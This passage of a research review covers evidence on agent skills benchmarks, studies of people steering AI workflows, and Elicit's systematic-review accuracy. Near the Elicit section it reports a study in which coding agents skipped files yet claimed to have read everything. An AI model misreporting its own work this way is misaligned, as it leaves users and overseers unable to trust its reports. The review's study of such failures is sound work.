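One task was to use US streamflow records to identify stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents made up a threshold or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and only 1.9% of runs passed. The skill named the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for this purpose, which a hydrologist could have done in a sentence, and explained how to calculate it. With the skill, 68.5% of runs passed.

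An ordinary skill would probably produce smaller gains. The organizers accepted a task only if skills made it much easier, and they chose skills from the top quarter for quality. On their 12-point scale, the skills in the benchmark averaged 10.1, while publicly available skills averaged 6.2. The benchmark shows what good procedures can do on tasks that need them, but it is much weaker evidence of how often people will find a skill that helps.

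Short, focused skills did best. Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points and those with two or three gained 19.0, but tasks with four or more gained only 10.1. Tasks with the longest documentation gained 0.7 points, although there were only five of them. These figures compare different tasks, so part of the difference may come from the tasks themselves. Still, they fit the evidence that irrelevant or excessive context makes agents less reliable.

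On 13 tasks, agents had a lower average pass rate with skills than without them. Li and colleagues read some of the failed runs and found skills that prescribed a heavier method than the task needed, led the agent away from a better approach of its own, or relied on software that the agent couldn't debug. They recommend that skill writers explain when a procedure doesn't apply and include a simpler fallback. The largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, or 4 of 54 runs, so chance may explain some of the drops.

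A skill also does nothing if the agent never opens it. In Google's own agent software, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened a skill in 90% of runs and had a pass rate of 61%. In OpenHands, an open-source alternative, the same model opened one in 54% of runs and had a pass rate of 53%. Without skills, its pass rates were much closer, at 36% and 34%.

### Do agents follow the procedure?

A pass rate doesn't measure whether an agent did the work the way the skill's author intended. Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) measured this separately in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*. They work at Tessl, a company that runs a public registry of skills. They generated about 1,000 tasks from 500 published skills and tested 19 configurations. A model then gave each solution one score for achieving the goal and another for following the skill's instructions.

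Most models could achieve the goal without the skills. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.3 out of 100 on achieving goals without them and 97.5 with them, but its score for following instructions rose from 59.8 to 88.0. Across the configurations, the average of the two scores rose by 5.5 to 22.1 points, mostly because the models followed instructions better.

Shaposhnikov and colleagues acknowledge that some of this gain is built into the test, since an agent that hasn't read the instructions can follow them only by luck. In one example, a skill required the new name of a command, and without the skill the agent used the old one. The researchers also told agents that the skills were relevant, so the agents didn't have to find the relevant skills themselves.

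Even so, this measure is closer to what Ought promised than a pass rate is. People who want to automate their own reasoning want the agent to do things their way, even when another way would also work. The best models largely do this when given written instructions, but others are much less dependable. Kimi K2.6 scored only 60.1 on instructions with the skill available, up from 48.7 without it.

The gains depended on the kind of advice. Skills for editing media files, which spell out formats and sequences of steps, raised the instruction score by 38.1 points. Skills for testing and code quality, which mostly describe general principles, raised it by 16.7. Shaposhnikov and colleagues conclude that knowledge is a good candidate for a skill when someone can write it as a workflow.

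### When agents write their own skills

Anthropic hopes that agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. In SkillsBench, Li and colleagues tested a simple version of this. An agent read the task and wrote a skill for it, using Anthropic's skill for writing skills, but had instructions not to solve the task itself. A fresh agent then tried the task with the new skill. The results were worse than with no skill at all:

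| Configuration | No skill | Skill written by the agent | Curated skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Li and colleagues looked for the causes in a small number of runs, mostly on tasks with extreme differences. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the second agent never opened or mentioned the skill. This explains why the skills didn't help, but it leaves the loss of more than 11 points in these two configurations largely unexplained, because an unread skill shouldn't make an agent perform worse than it would without one.

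In Claude Code, both agents worked in the same run, and writing the skill sometimes used up time needed for the task. On one task, converting a 3D scene to another file format, the first agent produced a correct file but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The run ended before the skill was finished.

When agents did use the skills, they tended to trust them too much. In a task to calculate the mass of a scanned object, the agent that wrote the skill assumed that the scan's coordinates were in millimeters and put the conversion into a script. In both runs, the second agent ran the script without questioning it, and its answer was off by a factor of about 1,000. The curated skill included a warning against this assumption. The organizers later changed the test to accept the millimeter reading as well, so the assumption may have been more reasonable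 than it first seemed. The example still shows that an agent can treat another agent's written guess as a rule.

The clearest success was hardly a reusable procedure, since it amounted to an answer key for one task. The task was to fix a web page that shifted around as it loaded, and the first agent had inspected the application and listed the faulty components and everything the test would check.

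In the February 2026 version of SkillsBench, self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points on average. That version used older models and a somewhat different set of tasks, and agents were simply asked to write down relevant procedures before starting. Self-written skills had no average benefit in either version, which is fairly good evidence that agents gain little by writing instructions for a task they haven't tried. The much bigger loss in June may come largely from how Li and colleagues ran the test.

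Curated skills raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points in the February version and 16.6 in the June version, although the average without skills rose from 24.3% to 33.9%. The tasks also changed between versions, so this is weak evidence about a trend, but there is no sign yet that better models have made expert procedures unnecessary.

### Turning experience into procedures

Experts usually learn a procedure by doing the work, and agents might also write better skills after practice. An agent starts every run with the same model and prompt, so a success doesn't change the next run unless something records it, as *Learning by Doing* (2026) points out.

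*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can turn such experience into skills for new tasks. The benchmark has 30 families of six tasks, and the tasks in each family share an underlying procedure. An agent practices on three of them. After a practice task, a model is called separately and given a summary of what the agent did and the results of the tests, and it can write or revise a skill. The skills then stay fixed while the agent attempts the other three tasks. In one of these, the need for the skill is hidden in a broader request. In another, a tempting shortcut fails on closer checking, and the third requires several skills together.

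Without any help, the ten models solved about 34.7% of the 90 new tasks on average. Lei and colleagues' results imply these average changes:

| Help available on the new tasks | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Curated skill, never revised | −2.4 |
| Curated skill, revised after every practice task | +0.8 |
| Agent's own skill, revised after failures | −2.6 |
| Agent's own skill, revised after every practice task | +0.4 |
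| Records of the practice runs, with no skill | +2.9 |

These differences are small, since 2.6 points is only two or three tasks out of 90. They give little reason to think that the agents had learned general procedures. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote skills that raised its success rate from 38.9% to 48.9% when it repeated the practice tasks, but lowered it from 37.8% to 32.2% on new tasks. The model had apparently recorded what worked on the particular tasks it practiced.

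Records of earlier runs helped agents slightly more than the skills they distilled from those records, probably because the skills left out useful details. Making the skills longer didn't solve the problem. When Lei and colleagues required agents to add scripts or reference files at every revision, the agents' own skills lowered success on new tasks by 1.1 points.

Curated skills did much worse here than in SkillsBench, probably because Lei and colleagues deliberately left gaps in them for the agents to fill. The skills covered the basic procedure but not the harder cases. People who write a skill from their most typical case may leave similar gaps, so the skill may not help with an unusual one.

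Tasks that required combining several skills were especially hard. Models averaged about 22% on them with no help, 24% with their own frequently revised skills, and 26% with the records. In communication and scheduling, no method solved any of these tasks. Large workflows made from reusable blocks depend on this ability, so the results make it seem less likely that users can simply combine blocks and have them work. These tests used models from mid-2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

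Agents can also try to extract procedures from existing material. In *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five automatic methods write skills from software repositories and long documents. Six models did the writing, and one fixed model then attempted 187 tasks with the results. It had three tries at each task:

| Source of the skill | Tasks based on code repositories | Tasks based on documents |
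|---|---|---|
| No skill | 13.8% | 23.4% |
| A simple prompt to write one | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Best of the five methods on average | 14.4% | 25.0% |

The best method's lead over no skill is well within the margin of error. Some methods did even worse when they had to write skills before seeing the tasks, as anyone writing a procedure for general use must. Skills from repositories often led to failures from missing software or broken setups, while skills from specialist documents led to misapplied rules and wrong formulas.

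A useful skill was possible for each of these tasks. While building the benchmark, Zhou and colleagues wrote a reference skill for each task, revised it using test-case results, and kept the task only if a model could pass with that skill. The automatic methods had no access to the test cases. As with Ought's placebo program, repeated testing against known answers probably mattered more than a good first draft.

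### Procedures for questions without an answer key

These experiments support part of Ought's original idea. An expert's procedure can improve the work of many models, and its users don't need to be experts. But somebody has to know the procedure, notice which parts an agent would get wrong, and write those parts down. So far, agents do this poorly, even after practice. According to Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills*, product managers, analysts and other specialists already write skills, so people who know the work are doing this task.

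There is much less evidence that skills improve the kind of reasoning Ought most wanted to help with. Every SkillsBench task has a result that a program can check. When Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks with the largest gains, they found that the skills supplied details such as working scripts, the right data source, and the exact file format the test required. These details are valuable, but they are a small part of deciding whether a policy is wise or a theory is promising.

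The instruction scores don't fill this gap, because Shaposhnikov and colleagues graded agents on how well they followed the skill, with no independent standard for whether its advice was right. An agent could therefore score well by following a bad procedure. A mistaken rule in a calculation, like the one about millimeters, eventually produces an answer that fails a test, but a similar mistake in a thirty-year forecast could end up in every copy of the skill and go unnoticed for decades.

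Even the question about blinding can only partly be checked. Experts could agree on which of 100 trials kept participants unaware of their treatment, and developers could score the skill against those answers. A careful reader also has to decide how much a lack of blinding should count against the result. It usually matters more when patients rate their own pain than when researchers count deaths, but reviewers will disagree about many cases in between. On these judgments, a test could measure how often the agent agrees with a particular reviewer, which is useful to someone who trusts that reviewer.

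## Studies of people who build and steer their own workflows

Ought wanted people to build workflows around their own judgment, which means choosing the steps, connecting them and noticing when one goes wrong. Since 2021, researchers have tested parts of this, mostly by comparing an interface that shows the steps with a chat window or a plain text box. Participants usually report feeling more in control when they can see the steps, but their results don't improve as often.

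### Eight operations and a chain

Wu, Terry and Cai (2021), in *AI Chains*, looked through 73 demonstrations of language models and sorted what the models could do into eight basic operations:

| Operation | Example |
|---|---|
| Classification | Decide whether a question has an answer |
| Factual query | Give the population of a US state |
| Generation | Write a two-sentence horror story about breakfast |
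| Ideation | List ways to fix slides with too much text |
| Information extraction | Find the airport codes for the cities in a travel request |
| Rewriting | Change a sentence from first person to third |
| Split points | Turn a paragraph of feedback into a list of problems |
| Compose points | Merge several problems and suggestions into one paragraph |

The main example in "AI Chains" is a blunt review of a talk by someone called Alex, which the user wants to make friendlier and more helpful. The first step splits the review into three problems: too much text, no clear structure, and no engagement with the audience. The next step generates suggestions for each problem separately, so that suggestions about the slides don't influence those about the audience. The last step combines the problems and suggestions into a friendly paragraph. Between steps, the user can delete a weak suggestion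 or add a better one. When the same model was given the whole task in one prompt, it wrote an impersonal paragraph that did not give concrete advice on all three problems.

Twenty employees of a large software company tried the method, including designers, linguists and data analysts. Half had no experience writing prompts. Each participant either rewrote the review or made English–French flashcards for a trip to Paris, once with a ready-made chain and once with a text box that ran the same model. Two judges compared the results without knowing which came from the chain. One preferred the chain's result 85% of the time and the other 80%. Participants took about the same time with either tool. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control at 6.2 with the chain and 4.5 with the text box.

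This is good evidence that people can use a task split into well-designed steps, but weaker evidence that seeing the steps helped, because nobody tested the same chain with its steps hidden. The researchers also designed both chains themselves.

At the end, participants could change the chain. Fifteen of the 20 suggested a change, and 11 got one to work. One person making flashcards replaced a step that listed types of conversation with one that wrote a journal of a day in Paris, hoping for less generic phrases. These changes are closer to what Ought promised than the main comparison is, although the participants started from a working chain. Nine participants found chains more complex and harder to learn than the text box, and four weren't sure how changing one step would affect the final result.

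### Building a chain from scratch

In a follow-up study, *PromptChainer* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), three designers and a developer at Google built chains for their own ideas, such as a music chatbot and a story writer. They connected boxes on a screen, each containing a prompt or a small piece of code. All four finished within the hour, and their chains averaged 5.5 steps. The study had no comparison condition, and the participants had chosen their tasks and drafted their prompts beforehand. The researchers acknowledge that the participants may well have picked tasks that were easy to split.

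Participants usually ran the whole chain, then looked at what each box had produced. This often led them to the failing step, but fixing it could be awkward. The story-writing chain made an outline, wrote a paragraph for each point and joined the paragraphs. Its builder wanted the story to finish with "The End" and added those words to the outline, but realized that the next step would turn them into a paragraph that just repeated "The End". With help from the study's facilitator, he moved the words to a piece of code at the end of the chain.

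A missing handoff between steps caused a harder problem in the same chain. The story began with a character called Morris who hated eating flies and ended by hinting that he liked them. Each paragraph came from a separate call to the model that hadn't seen the other paragraphs. No single call was at fault, so checking them one at a time wouldn't have revealed the contradiction.

Later tools were meant for a wider public. *Prompt Sapper* (2023) is a builder for people without technical training. Its developers ran three studies with 30 participants in total and concluded that it was useful and efficient. But the study of *FlowForge* (2025), a visual tool for designing teams of agents, recruited only people who already knew about agent workflows. Researchers still know little about ordinary use. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) reports that there is limited evidence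 on how people assemble agents on public visual platforms such as n8n, and *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) reports a similar gap in research on how people write skills.

### Subquestions as a test of an answer

People can also break a question into parts to decide whether to believe an answer they already have. *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl, 2022) studied questions that combine two facts, such as "Who is the mother of the Texas businessman who co-founded Ignite! Learning?" The model answered the whole question directly, and the researchers then asked it separately who the businessman was (Neil Bush) and who Neil Bush's mother was (Barbara Bush). If these answers don't fit the original one, something is probably wrong. The model got about 85% of the subquestions right when its main answer was correct, but 64%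 when it was wrong.

Fifty participants recruited online then had to predict whether the model's main answers were correct. Half of the answers were wrong, so guessing would give 50%:

| What participants saw, besides the question | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The model's answer | 58.2% |
| Its answer and the subquestions | 56.6% |
| Its answer, the subquestions and its answers to them | 63.5% |
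| The subquestions and its answers to them, without its main answer | 53.1% |

The gain of about five points is real but modest. Participants trusted the model too readily in every condition. The published figures imply that they spotted about a third of the wrong answers when they saw only the main answer, and about 45% when they also saw the subquestions and the answers to them.

The gain also depended on good subquestions. Those in this experiment came from an earlier project that had given a model hints about each question and filtered out poor results. When Xie and colleagues used three automatic programs to write the subquestions instead, a new group of 30 participants answered correctly only 53% to 58% of the time. For a question about the French name for a certain war, one program's first subquestion was "What is the name the french give to the war?", before the war had been identified.

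The model had produced its main answer without these subquestions, so they served more as a separate check on that answer than as steps in its reasoning. Someone using an ordinary chatbot can do the same by asking about parts of an answer in a new conversation, if they know which parts to ask about.

### Editing the agent's plan

An agent can also propose the steps and let the user change them. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports that users had little control over an agent's plan after their first prompt and often felt trapped when the agent carried it out badly. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the plan is a list of ordinary sentences that the user can edit, and the agent doesn't start until the user accepts it.

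*Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024) puts such plans into a document editor for researchers. The user highlights a question in their project notes, and the agent proposes steps such as finding papers and identifying common themes. The user can rewrite the steps, assign some to themselves, correct the results of one step and rerun the rest.

Sixteen computer science researchers each spent about 25 minutes using Cocoa on a question from their own work, and a similar time on another question using a chat window that ran the same agent. Their median rating for how easily they could steer the agent was 4 out of 5 with Cocoa and 3 with chat. Ratings for ease of use and general usefulness didn't differ significantly. The study didn't measure whether Cocoa led to better research. Participants tended to prefer Cocoa for structured work such as literature reviews, and chat for open-ended exploration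 or follow-up questions.

Data analysis allows a clearer test because answers can be right or wrong. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) compared a chat tool with two tools that split the work. One handled a single step at a time, showing its assumptions and then its code. The other covered the whole task in three phases, first assumptions, then a plan, then code. Users could edit everything in both of these tools.

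Eighteen people who regularly analyzed data in Python did two tasks with each tool. The researchers had chosen and altered the data so that the model always failed without help. For instance, when asked for the top-rated Nivea products, the model missed some of the company's sub-brands and didn't clean up the ratings. Participants felt more in control with the two new tools and found it easier to check the work. But they eventually solved nearly all the tasks with every tool, and took about as long with each.

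Editing an early step also caused problems, because the tool regenerated everything after it and discarded participants' later edits. Some participants therefore avoided early changes, and one worried about having to reread everything after each small correction. In preliminary research for *Plover* (2026), a system for steering agents that operate screen interfaces, participants similarly struggled to follow changes to a plan and to see what their own interventions had done.

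*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) describes a much larger experiment, with 248 people recruited online. An agent based on GPT-3.5 did six everyday tasks in a simulation. Some participants could edit its plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The table gives the share of runs in which the task came out right:

| Task | Agent's plan | No involvement | Edit the plan | Check each action | Both |
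|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Change an alarm | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The averages don't differ significantly, but the results on some individual tasks do. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Their edits made correct plans worse on average, most of all in the alarm task. Edits helped in the currency task, where the agent had put a purchase and a sale into one step although it could carry out only one action per step. Most people still didn't fix that problem.

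In the trip task, the plan was fine, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Checking each action let people catch this, and success rose from 6% to 23%. Editing the plan could not have prevented the mistake, because the agent made it after planning. Editing plans also increased participants' mental load, time pressure and frustration.

GPT-3.5 is now very old, and current models probably make fewer mistakes in tasks like these. Users would then have fewer mistakes to fix, but their edits could still make a plan just as much worse. The experiment is therefore a reason not to make people edit every plan, though it provides little evidence about experts who edit plans in their own field.

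### Do people check the steps they can see?

Ought's case for visible steps depends on people checking those steps carefully. Kazemitabaar's participants were told that they were responsible for finding the AI's mistakes, but in 31 of 108 attempts they declared the task finished while errors remained. This happened 13 times with the chat tool, 10 times with the three-phase tool and 8 times with the step-by-step tool. These differences favor visible steps but could easily be due to chance.

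One participant said that editable assumptions made them more critical, whereas with the chat tool they went along with its assumptions. But another felt less need to validate the result after inspecting each step. That is reasonable if the steps are right and fit together, but the story about Morris had a contradictory plot even though its paragraphs were acceptable.

A long record of steps can be hard to check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people reviewed the work of an agent that operates a computer. With a detailed display of its actions and summaries, they missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers tried other designs and found that focusing on the steps gave people useful context but could also justify relying too much on the agent. *HANSEL* (2026) suggests that such records are hard to use because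 they show every abandoned search and failed click along with the steps that matter.

Feng and colleagues coded video of the sessions to measure how participants spent their time. In Cocoa, people spent 33.6% of the session reading the agent's output, compared with 54.1% in the chat window. They spent 15.2% carrying out steps with the agent and correcting its results, compared with 3.1% on the nearest equivalent in chat. Feng and colleagues see this as a shift from passive reading to active involvement. That may be right, but the video can't show whether people caught more mistakes. Participants also passed nearly all of each step's output on to the next step. They may have been satisfied with it, but Cocoa keeps whatever the user doesn't remove, so the same thing would have happened if they hadn't looked at it.

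Programmers who use coding agents every day provide better evidence about habits. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed 10 software practitioners about the plans their agents write before changing any code. Six skimmed the plans, limited their reading time or simply passed through the review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

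Skipping a plan can be reasonable. One practitioner spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line, and others accepted plans because they could easily undo the changes. But another barely reviewed finished code because they had already seen the plan, and one estimated that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes later.

Careful reading has limits too. One plan relied on a connection that a network restriction made impossible. Another team had recorded the restriction deep in its own wiki, but the plan contained no sign of it. A reader who lacked this knowledge, which is the kind Byrnes described as missing, would probably have approved the plan.

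Felder and colleagues built Waypoint to direct developers' attention to the parts of a plan most likely to be wrong. It separates assumptions the agent has confirmed in the code from those it has not, and hides routine detail until someone asks for it. Developers can reject assumptions or comment on specific passages. Sixteen developers planned one new feature for a bookmark manager with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. They took longer to review and revise plans with Waypoint.

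The developers reported more control with Waypoint, and more of their requests were about what the software should do and how to test it. The extra time may be worthwhile for a change that would take days to undo. For small changes, some of the practitioners interviewed often skipped planning because it could slow them down.

Approval records don't show how carefully people read what they approve. Felder and colleagues note that engineers using one deployed system approved 82% of the coding plans it successfully generated. The rate could be that high because the plans were good or because the reviewers were tired.

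### Experts, novices and short sessions

Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than experience with AI. Kazemitabaar's participants checked the work mainly by reading code and looking at intermediate tables, and one said that "you have to know how to code". Someone who didn't would have had little use for the same steps. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, people who reported more experience with language models or automatic assistants trusted the agent more but didn't get better results. Those with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at telling whether the agent had succeeded.

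Novices may still benefit from a workflow that someone else has designed. In *AI Chains*, the people who had never written a prompt could use the chains, and some participants discovered operations they hadn't thought to ask for. The main benefit for novices may be a better method, while experts also get a chance to correct it. This reading is tentative because the researchers didn't set out to compare the two groups. *AI Chains* also excluded people who had never seen a language model in use, and its novices were technically skilled employees.

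Apart from the experiment with 248 people and the one on subquestions, the main comparisons had 16 to 20 participants each. Samples that small can reveal a strong preference but easily miss a moderate change in accuracy. For example, there were 8 premature finishes with the step-by-step tool and 13 with chat, a difference that might be a useful improvement or just chance. Most sessions lasted between one and two and a half hours, so they also provide little evidence about whether people keep checking once a workflow is routine, or whether building one is worth the effort over months of reuse.

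People may divide work with an agent differently in a longer trial, as they did with Cocoa. Researchers in a preliminary study had said they wanted to keep high-level reasoning and synthesis for themselves. In the lab, most of them gave every step to the agent, even steps that Cocoa had assigned to the user by default. Some were curious about what it could do, and one blamed the lack of time. Seven of the 16 then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects. They kept more of the steps, including deep reading, running experiments and working out what was new about their idea. One participant often kept the last step, which concerned the project's main innovation, because nobody had done it before and they didn't trust the agent with it.

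## Research tools in use: what Elicit and AI laboratories report

Researchers have used Elicit since 2021. In early 2022, about 1,500 people used it each month, more than 150 of them on more than five days a month. In a survey that February, 45% of respondents said they would be "very disappointed" if it went away. People mainly used it at the start of a project, to find papers and settle on a question. One researcher had already combined its literature review, rephrasing and summarization tasks by hand to compile a review for publication. Ought hoped to find out later whether the tool improved anyone's reasoning.

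It took Ought a long time to get even one of the literature review's subtasks working well. In late 2021, it worked on the step that answers a user's question in one sentence from a paper's abstract. GPT-3 could have copied the most relevant sentence from the abstract it was given, but it sometimes made up a finding. Training it further on examples made its sentences more relevant but at first made the fabrication worse. Several more rounds of training with better examples reduced misrepresentations to about 10%.

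### From custom workflows to an agent

The custom workflows that Ought had planned for late 2022 mostly arrived years later and in a different form, as the update log kept by Elicit (2026) shows:

| Date | What became available | Who joins the steps |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Notebooks, which put searches and summaries on one page | The user, one step at a time |
| Early 2025 | Systematic reviews | Elicit fixes the order, and the user sets the criteria |
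| December 2025 | Research agents, as a beta version | The agent |
| March 2026 | A programming interface for search and reports | The customer's programmer or agent |
| July 2026 | The same for whole systematic reviews | The customer's programmer or agent |
| August 2026 | The Research Agent, with more data sources | The agent |
| September 2026 | Skills that users write, and scheduled routines | The agent, following a user's instructions |

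Elicit's customers also changed. The company raised $22 million in February 2025 to expand beyond academia, and many of its newer examples come from drug development.

A systematic review tries to find every study on a question and reports how the reviewers chose and read them. Elicit divides the work into search, screening of abstracts, screening of full texts, extraction and a report. It records the searches, a supporting quote for every screening decision, and the reason for each exclusion, so someone who wonders why a trial is missing can look up the decision that removed it. It also links every extracted value to the passage, table or figure it came from. This is very close to what Ought wanted from visible steps.

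With the research agents that Elicit launched in December 2025, the user chooses a type of output, such as a comparison table, and describes the question (Elicit, 2025). The agent asks about sources, format and scope, turns the request into a program, and runs it. The user can watch and ask for changes afterwards, but doesn't have to break the question into steps.

Elicit's skills come closest to Ought's promise, nearly four years after the planned date. For example, a team can write down how it judges evidence so that colleagues can reuse the procedure. Later in September 2026, Elicit began turning its separate search and extraction tools into skills within the agent. It also added routines, which are tasks that the agent repeats on a schedule once the user has approved the instructions it proposes. In 2022, Ought had imagined a researcher training a model to watch for new papers on questions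 that mattered to them. A researcher can now ask for a routine that does this, without training a model.

The agent can also search saved papers, so it could handle Ought's example of looking through a personal library for open research directions. Users no longer have to describe the steps, but they also let the agent choose them.

People who can program have more control, because Elicit's API offers search, reports and systematic reviews as separate functions. Elicit describes an investment fund that runs scheduled research jobs and receives the reports as audio, and a healthcare agency that built the search into its own tool for preparing pitches. In a third example, a doctoral student highlights a claim in a draft, and a coding agent finds papers through Elicit and inserts the citations. These are showcase customers, and the student could easily overlook papers that contradict the claim,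 because the search begins after the claim is written.

Users can therefore combine Elicit's blocks much more freely than they could in 2022, but the easiest way is to ask the agent. It's unclear how many users write their own skills.

When an agent joins the steps, it can leave some out. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents. In two thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open some of the files. In about four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. Runs with such false reports missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs that covered every file. Ordinary code avoids this problem by passing every paper to the model, as the placebo program did with paragraphs.

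### Elicit's accuracy, step by step

Elicit says that it validates each block separately and that customers can therefore combine the blocks however a task requires and still get rigorous results. This is true only if the blocks are accurate and stay accurate in combinations that nobody has tested.

In May 2026, Elicit published results from 994 reviews by Cochrane, an organization that produces systematic reviews of health research. Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, report matching figures and give the sample for each stage. Four of the eight authors work at Elicit and four at Pfizer. They counted Cochrane's published decisions as correct:

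| Stage | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 7,532 studies from 888 reviews | Found 95.0% of the studies, averaged over reviews |
| Abstract screening | 6,093 papers from 108 reviews | Kept 96.9% of relevant papers and rejected 92.5% of irrelevant ones |
| Full-text screening | 377 papers from 74 reviews | Kept 99.5% of relevant papers and rejected 70.1% of irrelevant ones |
| Extraction | 319 tasks from 28 reviews | 95.6% correct |

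No stage used all 994 reviews, and the extraction result comes from only 28 of them, but the results are still strong. For comparison, Elicit cites figures showing that pairs of human reviewers keep 98% of relevant abstracts and reject 69% of irrelevant ones.

The usefulness of the screening step depends on the share of relevant papers in the search results. In the test, about 15% of the abstracts were relevant, and 70% of those that Elicit kept were relevant. A broad search often returns a much smaller share of relevant papers. If 100 out of 10,000 were relevant, a screener with the same error rates would keep about 97 of them along with about 740 irrelevant ones. People would still have far fewer papers to read, but only about one in nine of the papers passed to the next stage would be relevant, compared with 70% in the test.

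Several features of the evaluation probably made it easier. The search used the title of the finished review as its query, but researchers often start with a vaguer question. The evaluation counted only studies with a working DOI, a permanent identifier that some older and more obscure reports lack. The models may also have seen some of these published reviews during training. The extraction questions covered methods, participants and interventions, but not results, which readers usually care about most.

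### Why outside tests found more errors

*Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Systematic Reviews* reports much worse results for the search step. It checked Elicit's searches against the studies included in four reviews. Elicit's sensitivity averaged 37.9%, ranging from 25.5% to 69.2%, while the original searches averaged 93.5%. Elicit also found some suitable studies that the original searches had missed.

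Elicit's lists were also much shorter. On average, 39.6% of the papers it returned belonged in the review (its precision), compared with 7.55% for the original searches. Dividing sensitivity by precision suggests that the original searches returned roughly 12 papers for every study in the review, while Elicit returned about one. A list that short is a good introduction to a subject, but a systematic review needs a broader search. Tang and colleagues don't report the precision of their search, so its 95% sensitivity may come partly from a longer list. Elicit can now gather up to 40,000 papers for a review.

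Outside tests of extraction were less discouraging. Hilkenmeier, Pelzer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the AI Tool "Elicit" as a Semi-Automated Second Reviewer*, compared Elicit with human extraction on 602 data points from 43 studies of psychological factors in skin conditions. Elicit's answers matched the researchers' consensus 81.4% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the human reviewers. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

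When Elicit and the human reviewer gave the same answer, it was always correct. Their accuracy rates imply that both were right on at least 68% of the data points, so a person would need to recheck no more than about a third. Pairing a person with a model is useful because they seem to make different mistakes, while copies of one model often share them. However, the perfect record would be weaker evidence if the researchers reached their consensus mainly by settling disagreements, because the answers that already matched would have had little further checking.

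*Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Vogt and colleagues, 2025) compared Elicit's and human reviewers' extractions of seven kinds of information from 20 randomized trials. Elicit's answer contradicted or departed from the reviewers' in 4.3% of the 140 cases, matched it in 20.7%, had more information in 29.3%, and matched only partly in 45.7%. For the effects of the intervention, which Tang and colleagues' extraction test left out, 19 of 20 answers matched only partly.

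Revising prompts can improve accuracy, but the improvement may not last. Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, wrote 90 prompts for seven reviews in the life and environmental sciences. They revised each prompt on eight articles for up to five rounds, aiming for more than 87% accuracy, which allows one mistake if each article has one answer. Seventy prompts reached that target, but accuracy tended to be lower on eight new articles. Probably some prompts fit the first eight articles too closely and others had been lucky. For the same reason, any developer who improves a workflow by studying its failures, as Reppert and colleagues did, needs to test it on new cases.

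Lagisz and colleagues also found that the records that make Elicit's steps visible vary between runs. When they repeated an extraction from another account, 90% of the values agreed, but only 46% of the supporting quotes and 30% of the stated reasons did. In Elicit's high-accuracy mode, the figures were 77%, 10% and 0%. Some of the differences in quotes are harmless, since a paper may state its sample size in several places, and a quote still lets a reader check whether the value is right. But if another run gives the same value with a different reason, the stated reason is weak evidence of how the model arrived at that value.

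Newer versions of Elicit probably explain part of the gap between these studies and Tang and colleagues' results. Bianchi and colleagues submitted their paper in February 2025, and Elicit has since changed its models and search. But these changes can't explain the whole gap, because Elicit already reported extraction accuracy of 94% to 99% in March 2025, based on its own tests and some by outside teams.

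The studies also scored answers against different standards. Tang and colleagues used Cochrane's published tables, Hilkenmeier and colleagues used a consensus, and Bianchi and colleagues used a human reviewer's extraction. In Hilkenmeier and colleagues' data, a tool that made no mistakes would have agreed with the human reviewers only 86.7% of the time. Human answers can be more accurate than that, and Lagisz and colleagues found errors in less than 1% of theirs. A score in the eighties can therefore reflect errors by the tool or errors in the answers used to score it.

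Error rates also depend on what counts as an error. Elicit cites a randomized trial in which 1.0% of its extracted values were hallucinations, about the same as for experienced reviewers, across 5,100 data points. A tool can very rarely invent facts and still leave out half of what a reviewer wanted, which is roughly what Bianchi and colleagues found. Ought's 10% figure from 2022 measured misrepresentations in summaries, so the drop to 1.0% doesn't show a tenfold improvement.

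### From accurate steps to a reliable review

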